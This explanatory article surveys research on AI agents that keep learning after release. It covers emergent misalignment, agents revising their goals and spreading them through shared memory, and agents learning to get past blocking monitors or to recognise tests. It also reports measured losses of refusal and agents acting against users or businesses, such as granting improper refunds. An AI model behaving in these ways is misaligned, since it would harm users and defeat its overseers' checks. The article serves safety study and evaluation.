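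Learning on the job may also change how a model behaves in unrelated settings. Researchers have found that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. Subramani and colleagues suggest that companies could counteract such effects by giving a model that keeps learning a little character training every day.

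An agent could also revise its own objectives. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term *value systematization* for coming to see one's old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up a utilitarian, who cares primarily about maximising welfare. Such reasoning can lead to conclusions most people would welcome, such as concern for animals, or to monstrous ones.

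It isn't obvious that an agent would do this, since it can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning often requires asking whether a *subgoal* is worthwhile, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. They list several things that might extend the habit to its highest aims:

- Its instructions conflict, as when honesty would hurt someone.
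- Its developers ask it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the company wants to know if Claude disagrees with it after genuine reflection.
- It meets a situation in which people's preferences are unclear.
- It changes its mind about a concept on which its values depend. An agent that values conscious welfare might come to doubt that consciousness exists.

An agent with persistent memory can also keep the conclusions it reaches. Subramani and colleagues report no experiment in which an agent changed its highest aims this way, and they acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about how likely such a change is.

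Shared memory could then spread a changed goal from one copy to another. Several copies of Claude Code working on one project may already read the same instruction file. Suppose ten copies hold an odd conclusion. In each round of work, new copies replace the old ones, and each old copy that holds the conclusion passes it to an average of 1.2 new ones. After 20 rounds, $10 \times 1.2^{20} \approx 380$ copies hold it. If the average is 0.8 instead, the conclusion has probably died out by then. Alex Mallen, whose argument Subramani and colleagues cite, thinks that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a reason to influence later copies. Some chatbot personas have already spread by persuading users to share prompts that recreate them in other chats.

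### When safety training is no longer the last step

When a model is frozen at release, developers have what Subramani and colleagues call the *last-mover advantage*. They can apply their safety measures near the end of development, and no later training undoes them. Developers lose this advantage if an agent keeps learning after release, because what it learns later may override its safety training.

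Other safeguards also depend on the developer making the last change to the model. Some developers remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, from a model's training data. A frozen model can still read such material after release, but it can use only a limited amount at once, while a learning agent could study it for weeks. A malicious user could also supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time, which would be harder to catch than a whole dataset uploaded for training.

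Companies can have a second model monitor the agent and block suspicious actions. But if the agent learns from which actions are blocked, it is in effect training to get past the monitor. Developers could avoid this by preventing the agent from learning from any action the monitor blocks. To do so, they must keep control over when the agent learns, and this becomes harder as the agent directs more of its own learning.

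All of these problems are worse if people can't read what the agent has learned or limit how far it can drift from the version they tested. Someone can delete a bad note from a text file, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights. A readable memory could even improve safety by giving monitors something else to inspect, and persistent learning might let developers correct bad behaviour as soon as they see it. But if Byrnes is right that open-ended progress requires changes to the weights, the most capable learners will also be the hardest to inspect. Subramani and colleagues think companies may keep such systems mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots of them.

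### What happened when agents learned

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens to safety when agents update their weights, memory, tools or *workflow* (the steps they follow to produce an answer). In the memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and writing notes on the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in the context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told it to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9%.

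Another test covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers gave agents invented histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, such as offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. On average, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and in none when they had no memory. Because the researchers invented the histories, the result shows that a misleading memory can do a lot of harm, but not how often agents acquire one.

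They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten questions after every ten conversations. It behaved steadily until conversation 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The timing means little because the experiment used one simulated history and so few questions. But the example shows how an agent can pass every test for a while and then change because of a single experience.

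Shao and colleagues tested the *Absolute Zero* models, whose weights were updated through practice on programming exercises the models wrote themselves. All the models became less safe, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety fell gradually over a run of 200 training steps. Further safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the practice. Some of the models began as base models, which normally have not had full safety training, so those are a poor guide to how well finished safety training survives.

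Similar damage occurs when people choose the training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as a form of catastrophic forgetting, because training on harmless material can overwrite the weights that produce safe behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the examples that change the weights most do the most damage, while those that change them moderately teach the task with little loss of safety. Developers might therefore be able to prevent some of the harm by filtering an agent's training data.

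In the workflow test, an automatic method improved an agent's coding by having it write three answers and combine them into one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the final step favoured detailed answers and a complete malicious program is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless imitation.

Shao and colleagues also found that agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases designed to test whether they would create and reuse insecure tools. This result may reflect how often models write insecure code more than it reflects learning, though an agent that saves an insecure tool repeats the mistake when it reuses the tool.

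### Why harmless experience makes agents less careful

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of memory. Agents built on seven models completed ordinary web or household tasks, saved lessons from them, and then received harmful tasks. To check whether the extra text alone affected the results, the researchers also tested the agents with no memories but with longer instructions that took up the same space. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks the agents carried out.

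| Model | No memories | Memories from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The memories were evidently responsible. They recorded how to get things done but almost never when to stop, so they made the agents more inclined to act. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe.

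Some of the increase came from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined household cases in which memory had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. Depending on the model, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases mainly to the agent learning the correct output format. The agent had presumably been willing to do the harmful task before but had failed because it got the format wrong. A test that counts only completed harm can therefore make an incompetent agent look careful.

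Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks. An agent with a stored memory of refusing a request for a dangerous chemical may become less likely to order bleach. It needs a lesson about when to refuse, which is harder to write than an example of a refusal.

Learning also made personal assistants more capable but less safe in *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the assistants a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The assistants revised their instructions, memory procedures or tools as they worked through tasks, then did further tasks with learning switched off. The researchers compared each assistant with a copy that had never learned. In 720 tests, learning raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. The assistants that had learned failed 316 of the safety checks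 (43.9%), while the copies failed none.

That zero is misleading, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the unchanged copy behaved safely and the one that had learned didn't. Across all 3,435 versions of the safety tasks they tried, the assistants that had learned failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. This gap may also be too large, since the search kept revising tasks to widen it. But some of the failures clearly came from learning. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

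The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that small losses could add up. If an agent keeps 99% of its safe behaviour at each generation, after 50 generations it has

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

of what it started with, although a loss of 1% at a time would be hard to notice. The gradual loss during the *Absolute Zero* run fits this picture, but the memory experiments fit it less well. In Zhao and colleagues' main runs, safety dropped early and then levelled off, though it fell further in longer runs, and the customer-service agent changed all at once.

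These results partly support the pessimists, because the agents' behaviour deteriorated even as they got better at their work. But the agents mostly lost caution, and none of these tests showed one adopting a new overall aim. A short reminder restored some of the caution, which suggests that the agents still knew what people wanted but had stopped giving it enough weight.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

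If a frozen model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, testers can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 0.3% of similar ones, since

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

A pre-release test result will still hold next month if the model stays the same, but if the model learns after release, the result applies only to the version that was tested.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change in response to users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that giving in usually pleases people, so it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. Testing it more often could create another problem, because if the assistant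 also learns from the tests, it may learn to recognise them and behave well only while being tested.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that evaluators should study the paths a system's behaviour can take as it learns. Testing the system after every update would be ideal, but this quickly becomes impossible. If 100,000 customers each had an assistant that changed daily, a 1,000-question test would require 100 million questions a day.

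One proposal is to run many copies of the system with simulated users over many sessions before release. At intervals, evaluators would switch off learning and test each copy's abilities and behaviour. They would then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a system in a given state will change after particular experiences. Once the system is in use, the monitor could warn of trouble before it occurs.

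Predicting how an assistant will change may be impossible if small differences grow quickly, as they do in weather. Suppose two assistants differ by one part in a million, and each session doubles the difference. After 20 sessions, the two would no longer resemble each other. Measuring their starting states a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten sessions.

Simulations can also miss rare outcomes. If one history in 1,000 leads to dangerous behaviour that is hard to reverse, a test of 300 simulated histories has a 74% chance of including no such history. Among a million assistants in use, about a thousand would have one. Real histories may also be difficult to imitate, because after several months an agent's memory contains long chains of events, each affecting the next.

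Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to design systems that are easier to predict. A system might use an update method that makes small differences shrink, pause learning after a set amount of experience until someone retests it, or return to an earlier version when the monitor can no longer predict its behaviour. They also recommend that evaluators start running simulated histories and building predictive monitors for today's systems, because nobody yet knows how serious the obstacles to prediction are.

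The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping logs of what a system learns and requiring a new evaluation when the system has changed too much since testing. "Too much" is hard to measure. The customer-service agent went wrong because of one conclusion about refunds, which would hardly register as a change in a large memory. The initiative also wants researchers to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, but the tools for this are not ready.

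Evaluators can now read an agent's reasoning, at least for some models. Das and colleagues built a monitor that looked for unresolved risks in the reasoning of assistants running Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the assistants had revised their instructions or memory, but only 55% when they had revised their tools. An assistant can show no sign of risk in its reasoning and then run a tool that leaks private data, so evaluators need to inspect saved tools as well.

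### What the law assumes about updates

Much AI regulation also treats a model as a finished product. Wilf-Townsend points out that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of ability. That measure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities while in use, because an agent that improves by writing notes may use no additional computing power for training.

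The EU act allows for some learning after release. If a system is high-risk under the act, changes that the provider specified and documented at the original assessment do not require a new one. This rule suits a medical device that adjusts itself within known limits much better than an agent that decides what to learn.

Some legal scholars would rather regulate the companies that develop AI than individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes might happen after the model is no longer under the developer's control.

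Deciding who is responsible for harm would also become harder. In his example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the model for months, and it gradually learns to discriminate against clients. The insurance agent caused the change but did not intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer has the expertise to prevent such changes but no longer controls the model.

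Regulators could monitor each customer's version as it changes, or restrict how developers let models learn. Monitoring would raise privacy problems, because a record of what an assistant has learned may reveal details of its user's work and private life.
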